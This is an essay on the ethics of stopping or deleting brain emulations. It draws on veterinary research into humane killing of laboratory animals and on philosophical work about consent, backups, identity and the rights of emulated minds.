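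Reliability can reverse a ranking too. *A review of methods used to kill laboratory rodents* (Clarkson, Martin and McKeegan, 2022) describes a comparison in mice in which brain activity fell significantly 5 to 10 seconds after neck-breaking and 10 to 20 seconds after decapitation. Neck-breaking was faster, but the review also reports that it fails 21 percent of the time overall, often because the spine breaks too low down. If a failure leaves the mouse conscious for a minute, and the other times are the midpoints of their ranges, neck-breaking takes an average of 0.79 × 7.5 + 0.21 × 60, or about 18.5 seconds, against 15 for decapitation.

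### The dispute over decapitating rats

Decapitation is quick and leaves the brain free of drugs, which is why some laboratories use it on rodents. People have argued since the French Revolution about whether a severed head is conscious. Turner (2023), in *The Most Gentle of Lethal Methods*, recounts that in 1803 medical students shouted at seven severed heads and got no response. In 1905 a doctor called out the name of a man who had just been guillotined, and thought the eyes lifted and focused on him. Turner attributes the stories of living heads to reflexes and exaggeration.

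The modern dispute began in 1975, when Mikeska and Klemm recorded the EEG of six rats during decapitation. Fast activity continued for 5.6 to 29.5 seconds, with an average of 13.6, and the researchers concluded that this activity was consistent with pain and discomfort. The American Veterinary Medical Association then advised laboratories to avoid decapitation or, if they had to use it, to drop the head straight into liquid nitrogen.

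Critics pointed out that similar fast activity appears in anaesthetised animals and in dreaming sleep, so it can't be specific to pain. A 1991 study calculated that the oxygen level in a severed rat's head would fall too low for consciousness within 2.7 seconds. In 2000 the association's panel dropped its objection, and the current guidelines class decapitation as acceptable with conditions.

Some researchers still claim that the cut causes pain. Turner describes a 2013 study of ten lightly anaesthetised rats whose EEG shifted sharply towards higher frequencies after the cut, much as it does in calves whose throats are cut, and went flat within 15 seconds. The researchers interpreted the shift as a response to pain. Turner finds the samples too small to rely on and thinks consciousness probably ends within seconds. Clarkson and colleagues would rather use the longest estimates of how long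 it lasts until somebody settles the matter. Their caution makes sense as a policy, but the long estimates depend on the assumption that the measured EEG activity comes with experience.

### Awake and anaesthetised rats with the same EEG

Van Rijn, Krijnen and colleagues (2011), in *Decapitation in Rats*, tested that assumption by decapitating some rats awake and others under isoflurane anaesthesia. They got usable recordings from nine awake and eight anaesthetised rats, and focused on the 13–100 Hz band, which many researchers associate with alertness and the ability to feel pain.

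Power in this band fell exponentially and halved every 3.7 seconds, so the share left after t seconds was 2^(−t/3.7). To turn the curve into a time of unconsciousness, van Rijn and colleagues needed a threshold. In sleeping rats from their own database, power in the band was 78 percent of its waking level. Since sleep isn't deep unconsciousness, they chose a lower figure, 50 percent, and concluded that decapitated rats lose consciousness in 3 to 4 seconds. The same curve gives quite different answers for other thresholds:

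| Power left | Why someone might choose it | Time after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | Level in sleeping rats | 1.3 seconds |
| 50% | Van Rijn and colleagues' cautious choice | 3.7 seconds |
| 10% | Their definition of a flat EEG | 12.3 seconds |

The definition of "power" also affects the result. Van Rijn and colleagues measured it in volts, but electrical power depends on the square of the voltage. By the usual definition, power would have halved in about 1.9 seconds.

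The anaesthetised rats are a bigger problem for any such threshold. Before the cut, their EEG showed bursts of activity separated by near silence, quite unlike an awake rat's. After the cut, the two groups had almost the same EEG power, and it declined at the same rate. Both groups also made chewing movements about once a second.

Van Rijn and colleagues offer two explanations. EEG power may be a poor guide to consciousness, since rats that were unconscious a moment earlier produced as much of it as rats that had been awake. Or the cut may have been violent enough to briefly wake the anaesthetised rats. To support the second explanation, they cite an experiment in which a painful stimulus under deep anaesthesia sharply raised another EEG measure of consciousness.

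Under either explanation, the recording alone can't show whether an animal is conscious. If the anaesthetised rats stayed unconscious, the same power can occur with or without experience, so seeing it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. If they woke up, the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than the recording. The first possibility also undermines van Rijn and colleagues' own estimate, which assumes that consciousness ends when power falls to half its waking level.

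Sheep provide a similar puzzle. According to *Islam and Veterinary Science*, a review of the science behind halal slaughter, unstunned sheep with both carotid arteries cut had a flat EEG after 10 to 43 seconds. In sheep stunned with a current from head to back, the EEG took 40 to 51 seconds to go flat. Taken at face value, these times would mean that stunning, which is supposed to end consciousness, prolonged it.

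Van Rijn and colleagues call a flat EEG a solid basis for regarding a drug-free animal as completely unconscious, and it came after about 17 seconds in their awake rats. The EEG is therefore better at setting an upper limit on how long experience lasts than at finding the moment it stops. After decapitation, consciousness most likely lasts a few seconds, judging mainly by the oxygen calculation and how quickly men collapsed in the neck-cuff experiments.

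This experiment produced the slow wave that Zandt and colleagues later simulated. The wave appeared in every rat well after the EEG had gone flat, at about 50 seconds in the awake group and 80 seconds in the anaesthetised group. Van Rijn and colleagues also saw it in rats they killed with an overdose of pentobarbital, which veterinarians commonly use for euthanasia. Since the wave follows even this gentle method, its presence doesn't show whether a death was humane.

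### Gases that animals try to escape

Killing with gas takes long enough for the animal's behaviour to provide evidence of whether the method is humane. Argon and nitrogen have no smell and kill by replacing oxygen. Rats that had learned to enter a chamber for food still usually refused to enter, or left at once, when either gas had reduced the oxygen to less than 2 percent. The AVMA guidelines report that when argon replaced the air gradually, the rats always left before losing consciousness, typically once oxygen had fallen to about 7 percent.

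How long does an animal that can't leave have to endure this? If fresh gas flows in at a steady rate and mixes well, the oxygen level after t minutes is

O(t) = 20.9 × e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the chamber's volume divided by the volume of gas flowing in each minute. In one experiment, nitrogen entered at 39 percent of the chamber's volume a minute, so τ was 2.56 minutes and oxygen would have reached 7 percent after about 2.8 minutes. The rats collapsed after roughly 3 minutes. The worst of it may therefore have lasted only seconds, though the collapse time is too approximate to put a number on it, and milder distress could begin well before a rat gives up its food. The experimenters saw signs of panic before the rats collapsed, whatever the flow rate.

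Other animals react differently. Chickens and turkeys walk freely into low-oxygen chambers. Pigs kept eating with their heads in one until they lost their balance, and went back once they could stand. Mink leave after about as long as they normally hold their breath in a dive. The panel therefore accepts these gases, with conditions, for poultry and pigs but not for other conscious mammals.

Carbon dioxide is worse for rodents. Hawkins and colleagues report that mice and rats abandon food when the gas reaches about 12 to 18 percent, well below the concentration that would anaesthetise them. They also leave a dark chamber as it fills with the gas and enter a brightly lit one, which rodents normally avoid. People begin to feel short of breath at about 8 percent and severely breathless at about 15. A chamber already full of the gas causes pain in the eyes and airways, while filling it slowly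 avoids the pain but may prolong the fear.

Most rodents stay put the first time they breathe an anaesthetic vapour such as isoflurane, at least until they are unsteady. On later exposures they are more likely to leave and tend to leave sooner, possibly because they remember how it felt. A method that is gentle for one animal can therefore frighten another that has been exposed to it before.

Avoidance alone doesn't prove suffering. Hawkins and colleagues note that even the worm *C. elegans* avoids high concentrations of carbon dioxide, and a simulated worm could presumably do so too. Avoidance is harder to explain as a reflex when the animal has to give up something it wants. In rats, tests of this kind show that distress comes before the cortex shuts down, as it does in dying people who are short of breath.

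### The BrainEx precautions

In one experiment on dead animals, the researchers had to allow for the possibility that consciousness would return. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues at Yale reported connecting the brains of pigs killed for food to BrainEx, a system of pumps and filters, four hours after death. The system circulated a blood substitute through the brains for six hours. The blood vessels responded to drugs, the cells used oxygen and glucose, and individual neurons could still fire in slices taken afterwards. The whole brains showed none of the organised electrical activity associated with awareness.

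The researchers had worked to prevent organised activity in the brains. The blood substitute contained a drug that blocks neural activity, and they monitored the brains' electrical activity. If organised activity had appeared, they were ready to suppress it with anaesthetics and cooling.

Monitoring electrical activity was a reasonable precaution even though the EEG can't show whether an animal is conscious. The researchers could decide beforehand to stop any organised activity without knowing whether it would mean that a pig was aware, and a false alarm would have lost them one experiment.

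The drug also had a drawback, because it left open whether the brains could have recovered organised activity without it. Somebody running an emulation usually wants that activity, so blocking it all the time would defeat the purpose. The other half of the precaution, a response agreed beforehand such as an automatic freeze, suits an emulation better.

### Criteria that carry over to an emulation

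Many of the criteria do not apply to emulations. Nobody has to catch one, hold it down, find a vein or move it to an unfamiliar chamber, and there is no body for a scavenger to eat. An operator can stop an emulation while it sits in its own simulated living room.

But an emulated person may still dread being stopped. Stopping them without warning would spare them that dread, though it would also deny them any say in the decision. The veterinary guidelines don't help with this conflict because they cover nonhuman animals, which can't give consent. For an emulated mouse, avoiding fear would usually be enough. An emulated person could agree in advance to be stopped without warning under certain conditions, much as patients leave instructions about resuscitation.

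The requirement to prevent pain and distress before unconsciousness applies in full to emulations, and some of the veterinary rules have close equivalents in software. In electrocution, for example, a current that misses the brain can stop the heart and leave the animal conscious for 10 to 30 seconds or more, so the panel requires that the animal lose consciousness before its heart stops or at the same time. An operator who shut down an emulation's simulated heart and lungs before its simulated brain could make the same mistake, if the model links those organs to the brain.

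Disconnecting the emulation's speech and movement while its brain keeps running would be like giving an animal a paralysing drug. The emulation would stop responding, and anyone watching would probably assume that the person had gone.

Simulated drugs would need the same care as real ones. A virtual sedative might stop an emulation from answering without making it unconscious. Species may also react differently to the same event. An emulated pig might lose consciousness calmly in simulated nitrogen, while an emulated rat might panic.

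How long a severed head shows signs of life can vary greatly between species. Turner cites a study in which eels' severed heads did so for up to eight hours, and the guidelines don't accept decapitation alone for fish. An emulation whose cells don't need oxygen would show signs of life for even longer.

Time to unconsciousness also matters for an emulation, but the operator has to decide whether to measure it in real time or simulated time. A focused microwave beam, one of the fastest methods in the guidelines, makes a mouse unconscious in less than a tenth of a second. A freeze takes no simulated time once the current step is finished.

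Reliability should be easier with software, because operators can practise on a network that nobody thinks is conscious. They would need many practice runs, though. If a stop command failed 21 percent of the time, as neck-breaking does in mice, ten tests in a row would still succeed about 9 percent of the time (0.79¹⁰). After 300 tests without a failure, operators could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 1 percent. This holds only if the tests resemble the real event, including its size and the number of processors, since some faults appear only in large runs.

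An operator can record every simulated voltage, which no veterinarian can do for a rat. But the problem seen in the anaesthetised rats remains, because even a complete record wouldn't show which activity the emulation felt. Methods that leave no interval of failing activity are easier to defend because nobody has to decide when experience ended.

The criterion of irreversibility changes most when applied to emulations. Veterinarians want an irreversible method because an animal that seems dead may otherwise wake up injured or in a disposal bin. The guidelines require staff to confirm death for the same reason. A frozen emulation with an intact saved state can wake up unharmed, and the operator can undo a mistake, so a reversible method is safer in this case.

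Stopping one run may not accomplish what the operator intended. Suppose someone stops an emulation because it is in constant, untreatable agony. If a backup from an hour earlier contains the same agony, a colleague or an automatic script could start it again. Ending the suffering for good would require finding and deleting every such copy, and confirming death would require searching the backups. But deleting a checkpoint from before the agony began would destroy the person's chance of a good life.

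Another copy may be running at the moment of the stop. If the two have been in identical states throughout, it's hard to say what anyone has lost. If they separated a year ago, the stopped one has a year of memories that the other's survival doesn't preserve.

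## Comparing ways of halting an emulation

An operator could stop an emulation in at least six ways. They differ mainly in how long the simulated brain runs in an abnormal condition before it stops. The durations in this table are in simulated time.

| Method | States along the way | Length | Possible distress | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, state saved | None | None | Dread beforehand | The save fails, or nobody ever restarts it |
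| Freeze, then deletion | None | None | Dread, probably worse | A forgotten copy survives, or the deletion was a mistake |
| Sleep or anaesthesia, then freeze | Drowsiness or drug effects, then unconsciousness | Seconds to about half an hour | Unpleasant onset, nightmares | The drug stops movement but not experience |
| Weakening inputs or connections | Fading senses, confusion | Up to the operator | Isolation, disorientation | Inhibition fails first and causes a seizure |
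| Processors shut down in turn | Growing loss of brain function | Up to the operator | Losing abilities while awake | The person can't report what is happening |
| Simulated body dies | Breathlessness and pain, then perhaps the dying sequence | Minutes to days | Air hunger, pain, fear | The brain doesn't need oxygen and stays awake |

The two kinds of freeze differ only in what happens to the stored numbers afterwards, which the operator can decide later. Waiting a month before deletion gives relatives, doctors or a court time to object, so even an operator who means to delete an emulation has good reason to save it first.

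The main risk of waiting is that somebody steals the file. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, an account of a 2013 talk by Sandberg, mentions illegal copying of digital minds as a danger. Whoever has the file can run it, and the emulated person can't object until they are already running. An operator could encrypt the file and divide the key among several people, so that nobody could restart the emulation alone.

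### Stops that take time

Fading an emulation out sounds gentler than stopping it dead, perhaps because people think of dimming a light. But a brain with weakened connections is still running, and it may behave quite unlike a drowsy one. A toy model shows one danger. Let r be the average firing rate, I the input from outside, and E and N the strengths with which the cells excite and inhibit each other. The rate settles where

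r = I + (E − N) × r, which gives r = I / (1 − E + N)

| Change to the connections | E | N | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.0 | 10 × I |
| Both 10% weaker | 1.71 | 0.9 | 5.3 × I |
| Excitation 10% weaker | 1.71 | 1.0 | 3.4 × I |
| Inhibition 10% weaker | 1.9 | 0.9 | Rises without limit |

When only inhibition weakens, each round of activity triggers an equal amount in the next and the input adds more, so the firing rate keeps climbing, much as in a seizure. A program that weakened synapses in an arbitrary order could cause this if it happened to reach the inhibitory ones first. Real circuits have other mechanisms that limit activity, so the exact numbers mean little, but an operator using this method would need to weaken excitation first, or excitation and inhibition together.

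Weakening the senses first avoids seizures but leaves the person thinking clearly while they go blind, deaf and numb. If the fade takes ten minutes, that could be terrifying. If it takes a tenth of a second, the person probably has no time to react, but the fade has little advantage over a freeze. An analogue chip is an exception because it can't stop between two time steps. On such a chip, the operator could raise every cell's firing threshold at once before cutting the power, so that the cells go silent instead of firing a last burst.

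If processors are shut down one after another on a synchronous simulator, the first shutdown amounts to a freeze unless the builders have added a way for the others to continue. On a real-time machine, the rest of the brain keeps running. With 1,000 processors and one shutdown a second, the process takes nearly 17 minutes.

If each processor holds cells scattered across the brain, every region has lost a tenth of its cells after 100 seconds. If each holds a block of neighbouring tissue, the person loses particular abilities in turn, and the order matters a lot. Someone who lost the language areas early might stay aware for many minutes without being able to tell anyone. Starting with the deep structures that keep the cortex awake would in principle be safer, provided the emulation depends on them as a living brain does. The operator also has to save the state before starting, because a state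 saved halfway through describes a damaged brain.

Letting the simulated body die is the only method that includes the breathlessness and pain that trouble dying people. A researcher studying cardiac arrest might still choose it because they need the arrest to happen, though they could often simulate a piece of tissue instead of a whole brain. *Guidelines for Euthanasia of Lab Animals*, from the American medical university RFUMS, lists compatibility with the experiment's aims as a criterion alongside speed, painlessness and reliability. An emulated person might also want what they regard as a natural death. The operator could prevent most of the suffering by leaving the pain and breathlessness signals out of the simulation.

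### An example with numbers

One way to compare methods is to estimate the seconds of distress that each would cause on average:

expected distress = length × chance that the person feels it × chance that it is distressing if felt

Suppose a simulated energy failure produces a 30-second surge of brain activity. If, for illustration, there is a 5 percent chance that the person feels the surge and a 20 percent chance that it's distressing if they do, the expected distress is 30 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.3 seconds. Someone who learns an hour ahead that an operator will stop them, and dreads it the whole time, has 3,600 seconds of distress, 12,000 times as much.

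| Episode | Length (seconds) | Chance felt | Chance distressing if felt | Expected distress (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 30 | 5% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Surge, if certainly felt | 30 | 100% | 20% | 6 |
| Surge, if certainly felt and distressing | 30 | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| A minute of air hunger before the surge | 60 | 90% | 90% | 48.6 |
| Air hunger for an hour in a brain that doesn't need oxygen | 3,600 | 90% | 90% | 2,916 |
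| Ten seconds of dread | 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| An hour of dread | 3,600 | 100% | 100% | 3,600 |

The probabilities that the surge is felt and that it is awful hardly affect the comparison with an hour of dread, which depends far more on how long each episode lasts. Even if the surge were certain to be both felt and awful, it would count as 30 seconds, less than 1 percent of the hour.

The formula treats every second of distress as equally bad, which is its weakest point. If the surge were certain to be agony, and agony were 100 times as bad per second as dread, the surge would count for 3,000 seconds of dread, nearly as much as the hour. With the original probabilities, agony would have to be 12,000 times as bad as dread for the surge to match the hour. People disagree about how much worse the worst pain is than ordinary fear, and anyone who thinks the difference is enormous could reasonably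 reverse the ranking.

The average of 0.3 seconds of distress reflects a 1 percent chance of 30 seconds and a 99 percent chance of none. Stopping one emulation this way will probably cause no distress, but an operator who stops 10,000 should expect to cause about 100 people 30 seconds of distress each.

Dread is a reason to choose one method over another only if the person fears one more. Someone afraid of ceasing to exist will be just as afraid before a freeze as before a simulated heart attack. The biggest difference between methods is in the run-up, since one minute of air hunger scores about 160 times as much as the surge that follows. On these numbers, an operator should rule out simulated suffocation, use a freeze if possible, and put most of the remaining effort into deciding how to tell the person.

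### Sedation before the stop

The usual argument for sedating an emulation before halting it is that the stop might not be clean. On a real-time machine, for instance, the stop command might reach only some of the processors, and the rest of the brain would keep running until somebody noticed. An emulation that was already unconscious would not feel this.

Sedation is worth it, as far as distress goes, if

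q × D × e > s

where q is the chance of an unclean stop, D is how many seconds of distress it would cause, e is the chance that the sedative prevents that distress, and s is the expected distress from the sedation itself. Suppose the onset of the drug lasts 20 seconds and has a 10 percent chance of being unpleasant, so s is 2 seconds. If 1 percent of stops are unclean and each causes a minute of distress, a drug that works 90 percent of the time saves 0.01 × 60 × 0.9 = 0.54 seconds, and sedation does more harm than good. The break-even rate of unclean stops is about 3.7 percent. But if an unclean stop could go unnoticed for an hour, sedation saves 32 seconds even at the 1 percent rate, and is clearly worth it.

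A better stop command can achieve the same thing by lowering q, and operators can test it on networks that nobody thinks are conscious, which they can't do with a sedative. Drugs such as propofol act largely by strengthening inhibition at particular receptors. An emulation that represents each synapse as a single number doesn't include those receptors, so the modeller would have to imitate the drug, perhaps by scaling up every inhibitory connection. That might make the person unconscious, or only weak and unable to speak.

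To check that the emulation is unconscious, the team could compare its simulated EEG with recordings from patients on the same drug, or disturb a patch of simulated cortex and see how far the response spreads. They could also wake the emulation and ask what it remembers, but many sedatives block memory too, so an emulation that was awake and frightened throughout might report nothing. Repeated tests could cause it more suffering than the shutdown would.

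Simulated sleep needs no drug model, because a good enough emulation would sleep anyway. But a person who knows they won't wake may lie awake for hours, or fall asleep and have a nightmare. An operator who can read the whole state could wait for deep, slow-wave sleep before freezing the emulation, since vivid dreams are less common then.

The best reason for sedation may be that people want it. If the idea of falling asleep first comforts someone enough to cut an hour's dread by a tenth, it saves the equivalent of 360 seconds of dread, far more than the 2 seconds sedation adds. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't insist on sedating someone who finds sedation more frightening than the freeze.

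Sedation also complicates a restart. An emulation restarted from a state saved under sedation will wake up groggy, as patients do after an operation. If the operator instead restarts it from a state saved before sedation, the person wakes clear-headed and loses only the memory of the minutes after the save.

### Forewarning, consent and fear

Because dread of being halted can outweigh everything else, an operator might prefer to give no warning. The person would then lose the chance to object, say goodbye or settle their affairs. Few people would mind much if they were only frozen for a few minutes, but a person being deleted would have no say in the most important decision of their life.

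Some of the dread may come from mistaken ideas about what a freeze is like. Hayworth imagines a doctor explaining surgery with the brain chilled to 10 °C. The incredulous patient asks whether the plan is to kill them for an hour and bring them back. The doctor concedes that the patient will meet most of the legal requirements for death, but says animal research suggests they'll simply "reboot". Operators could offer an emulated person better evidence, such as a record of that person's earlier restarts. This should ease the dread before a temporary freeze. Before a deletion, it can calm fear of the process but not fear of losing everything afterwards.

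Agreeing well in advance on the conditions for a halt, without setting a date, isn't necessarily kinder than giving a week's notice. Somebody given a week's notice who broods for an hour a day spends 7 hours in dread. Somebody who knows that an operator may stop them at any time in the coming year, and worries for five minutes a day, spends about 30. An open-ended agreement probably suits people who rarely think about being stopped.

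An operator could also save the emulation's state, ask the person whether they agree to a stop, and, if they say yes, stop the run that answered and keep the saved state in storage. The stored person has never had the conversation. The dread lasts only as long as the conversation does, so if that takes five minutes, there are 300 seconds of dread instead of 3,600. However, the run that agreed still has to end and knows that it will be stopped.

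The arrangement is also easy to abuse. An operator who hears no could restore the saved state and ask again in different words. If each new wording had a one in ten chance of getting a yes, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one. To prevent this, the first answer would have to be binding.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a harder case, a fictional brain emulation called Emma. She is the main example in their argument that making advanced AI systems safe could involve seriously mistreating them, if the systems have interests of their own. A company builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts her by trial and error until she is useful and safe. In the process, it deceives her about where she is, erases her memories and deletes many versions of her.

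Bradley and Saad doubt that she could consent to this, for several reasons. Nobody can ask for her consent before the process that gives her a mind capable of consenting. Consent should be informed, but the company's safety tests depend on deceiving her. Her mind keeps changing, so agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. They also think consent needs stronger evidence when the treatment isn't mainly for the person's own benefit, as when somebody offers a kidney to a stranger.

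These objections apply less to an emulation of a particular adult, who could have agreed before the scan to terms for stopping the emulation. But that agreement might not bind it, especially years later or after copying. Sandberg raised a similar question with Live Science, asking whether a contract still applies to both copies of a person who signed it.

An operator could also edit out the fear. Bradley and Saad discuss a thought experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to want nothing more than to dive into the Sun, and to die in ecstasy. Sun Probe feels no dread, but making it may still be wrong if the mission is trivial, because it would value its own life too little. It may also be wrong to create a mind without giving it a chance to reflect on its values and change them. Bradley and Saad add that nobody could write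 such values into an emulation from the start, so the company would have to instil them through training. It seems fair to remove someone's fear at their request, as a nervous patient takes a tranquilliser before surgery, but removing it so that they won't object is closer to brainwashing.

### Sandberg on partial death

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always ends experience and identity irreversibly. For an emulation, these harms need not occur together. One that is destroyed while risking its life and then restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup. Sandberg calls this a partial death and considers it less bad than an ordinary one.

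He leaves open whether an emulation should be allowed to volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if a backup will replace it. Current rules on self-experimentation forbid this on the grounds that some acts are never acceptable for science, though he notes that views about acceptable risk have changed. A backup would preserve most of what the volunteer would lose by dying, but the run that undergoes the experiment would still feel the pain.

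Partial death is much less serious than death only if the restored emulation is the same person as the one that was destroyed. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, accepts that people may have no better standard of identity at present than psychological continuity, the close links between someone's earlier and later thoughts and memories. But he compares identity with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, people might reasonably have said that a man was the father if he accepted the role and the mother accepted him. Genetics then supplied a further fact that many people care about. A future theory of consciousness might do the same for identity, and might imply that only one of several identical successors is the original person, or that none is. A restored backup could then be a new person with the dead person's memories.

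### Emulated patients and euthanasia

The opposite worry is that people will be unable to stop emulations that ought to be stopped. Sandberg thinks early brain scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to care for. In his 2014 paper, quoted in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, he writes that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological person in some condition, it is wrong to do it to an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories could therefore end up with many emulated "patients" that use a lot of resources, teach researchers nothing and have no realistic chance of a cure.

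Michael Cook, MercatorNet's editor, thinks this shows the whole approach is absurd. He argues that if basing respect on consciousness leads to rights for software and to huge, unnecessary dilemmas, people should question the premise, along with much of the case for animal rights. He also expects that none of it will ever happen. But a duty isn't absurd just because it is expensive to fulfil. The cost of caring for brain-damaged people or emulations is no evidence that they can't suffer.

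Freezing the patients would remove most of the cost, since a frozen emulation needs storage but no computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would take one to two terabytes. If memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human one would take roughly 1,200 to 2,400 terabytes. Storing it would still be much cheaper than running it. Sandberg isn't sure that researchers would be allowed to store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better version. In his 2013 talk, as Gizmodo reports, he also asked whether emulations whose existence isn't worth experiencing, or who can't express their wishes, should be permanently shut down or stored indefinitely.

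Storage has a large advantage over the options for a human patient in untreatable agony, who suffers while doctors and relatives decide about euthanasia. A frozen emulation doesn't suffer, so nobody has to hurry, and it is worth waiting for a possible future treatment. The drawback is that the decision can be postponed indefinitely. If the disk fails after a century, the emulation dies without anyone having decided that it should.

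MercatorNet asks whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies exist, and whether repeatedly deleting the copies would respect its dignity. If the animal is in pain, the more practical question is how many copies are in pain.

### Why a painless stop may still be wrong

*Value of a Computational Process?* (2012) describes a case with hardly any of the usual complications. A happy person has a terrible accident, but doctors scan the brain and run it as an emulation. The emulated person asks for solitude, cuts off all contact with the world and enjoys being an introvert. Someone then suggests switching the emulation off.

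Suppose a hermit emulation were frozen without warning and its state then wiped. The hermit would feel no pain or dread, and nobody would notice the loss. If this still seems wrong, as it does to most people, the reason must be that the hermit loses the rest of their life, as deprivation accounts of death hold, or that somebody overrode their wishes. The second reason can apply even when the first is weak. A hermit with one unpleasant week left to live would lose little by an early stop, but it could still override their wishes.

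A 2010 Gizmodo article included a right not to be shut down against one's will in its proposed list of rights for human-like emulations. It also reports Sandberg's suggestion that emulations might have "time-rate rights", such as a right to run fast enough to interact with other people. Without such rights, an operator could easily get round a right against shutdown by slowing an emulation down. Someone slowed down a million times wouldn't have been shut down, but they'd have one second of experience every 11 or 12 days.

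Bradley and Saad count wrongful destruction among ten wrongs that the company in their story is likely to do to Emma. They accept that a person might survive some drastic changes, including memory erasure. But the company deletes copies entirely, and destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there's some special justification. Bradley and Saad consider three possible justifications.

The company has a weak claim to self-defence, although an uncontrolled Emma could be dangerous. Many of the versions it destroyed were too confused to threaten anyone, and the later ones posed no immediate threat. Bradley and Saad compare destroying them to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could lead to a catastrophe. The company also created the danger knowingly, so it can hardly use that danger as an excuse.

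Bradley and Saad think the company's best defence is that the versions were suffering so much that destruction was the lesser misfortune. But this defence works only if the company admits to the other wrongs.

The company might instead keep backups. This reduces the destruction, but Bradley and Saad doubt that it solves the problem, because it adds to the number of beings the company has wrongly created. They also ask what rule for when to make backups would be reasonable, and what would prevent somebody from eventually destroying the backups too.

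The argument doesn't require certainty that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter at least as much as an ordinary human's, and that even a 1 percent chance would be enough to require a justification. They point out that nobody would accept a risk close to that from an airline or a drinks company. The argument is persuasive for deletion, where the loss may be a whole life, but it doesn't show that every deletion is wrong. An emulation who asks to be deleted after a long life, well informed and under no pressure, isn't in Emma's position.

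The hardest cases may be routine ones. In the story, Emma splits a problem into parts and gives them to copies that exist just long enough to solve them. If a copy lives for an hour and its original carries on, Sandberg's idea of partial death suggests that the loss is about an hour of memories. If the copy is a distinct person, as Bradley and Saad's argument about deleted versions suggests, it loses everything it could have gone on to do. How the copy views its end affects how much it suffers. If a thousand copies a day each spent their hour in dread, that would add up to 1,000 hours of dread, while copies that thought of the end as forgetting an afternoon might not mind. Merging the copy's memories back into the original, if that were possible, would remove most of the loss.

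Kent asks whether running the same life N times is worth about N times as much as running it once, or about the same. In his example, the life of a woman called Alice is run many times on isolated computers with identical inputs, including identical "random" numbers, so the copies never diverge. If the values add up, deleting one of two identical runs destroys a full life's worth of value. If they don't, deleting it destroys almost nothing as long as the other run continues. On this second view, the deletion should happen without warning, because telling only one copy that it is about to end would make the two different.

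### Emergency stops

An operator may have a duty to freeze an emulation that is in serious distress, because the person usually can't end the distress themselves. They can't leave the computer and may be unable to call for help. The duty is clearest when a fault causes the distress, as when a simulated body signals suffocation to a brain that will never pass out. Bradley and Saad's point about uncertainty also applies here, since a freeze does little harm even if the emulation felt nothing.

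Distress alone isn't enough reason to freeze an emulation. Runners suffer in a race but don't want to be stopped, and most grieving people wouldn't want to be suspended until their grief could be edited out. If the person can answer, the operator should ask first. If they can't, or if the emulation runs so fast that a question would take hours of its subjective time, freezing is the safer guess. People could also set limits in advance, such as asking for a freeze if they scream for more than ten seconds.

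An emergency freeze has to preserve the emulation's state, because an emergency justifies pausing the emulation but not deleting it. The operator then has to find the cause and respond to it, which could mean restoring the simulated oxygen or giving a virtual painkiller.

The operator then has to choose where to restart. Continuing from the frozen state preserves the person's memory of what happened, including the pain. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint erases that memory and everything else since the checkpoint. Many people would gladly lose ten minutes of agony, but some would want to know that it had happened. Once the cause of the pain is gone, the operator can wake the person from the frozen state and let them choose, unless they are still too distressed to think about it. If they choose the checkpoint, somebody should leave them a note explaining the missing time.
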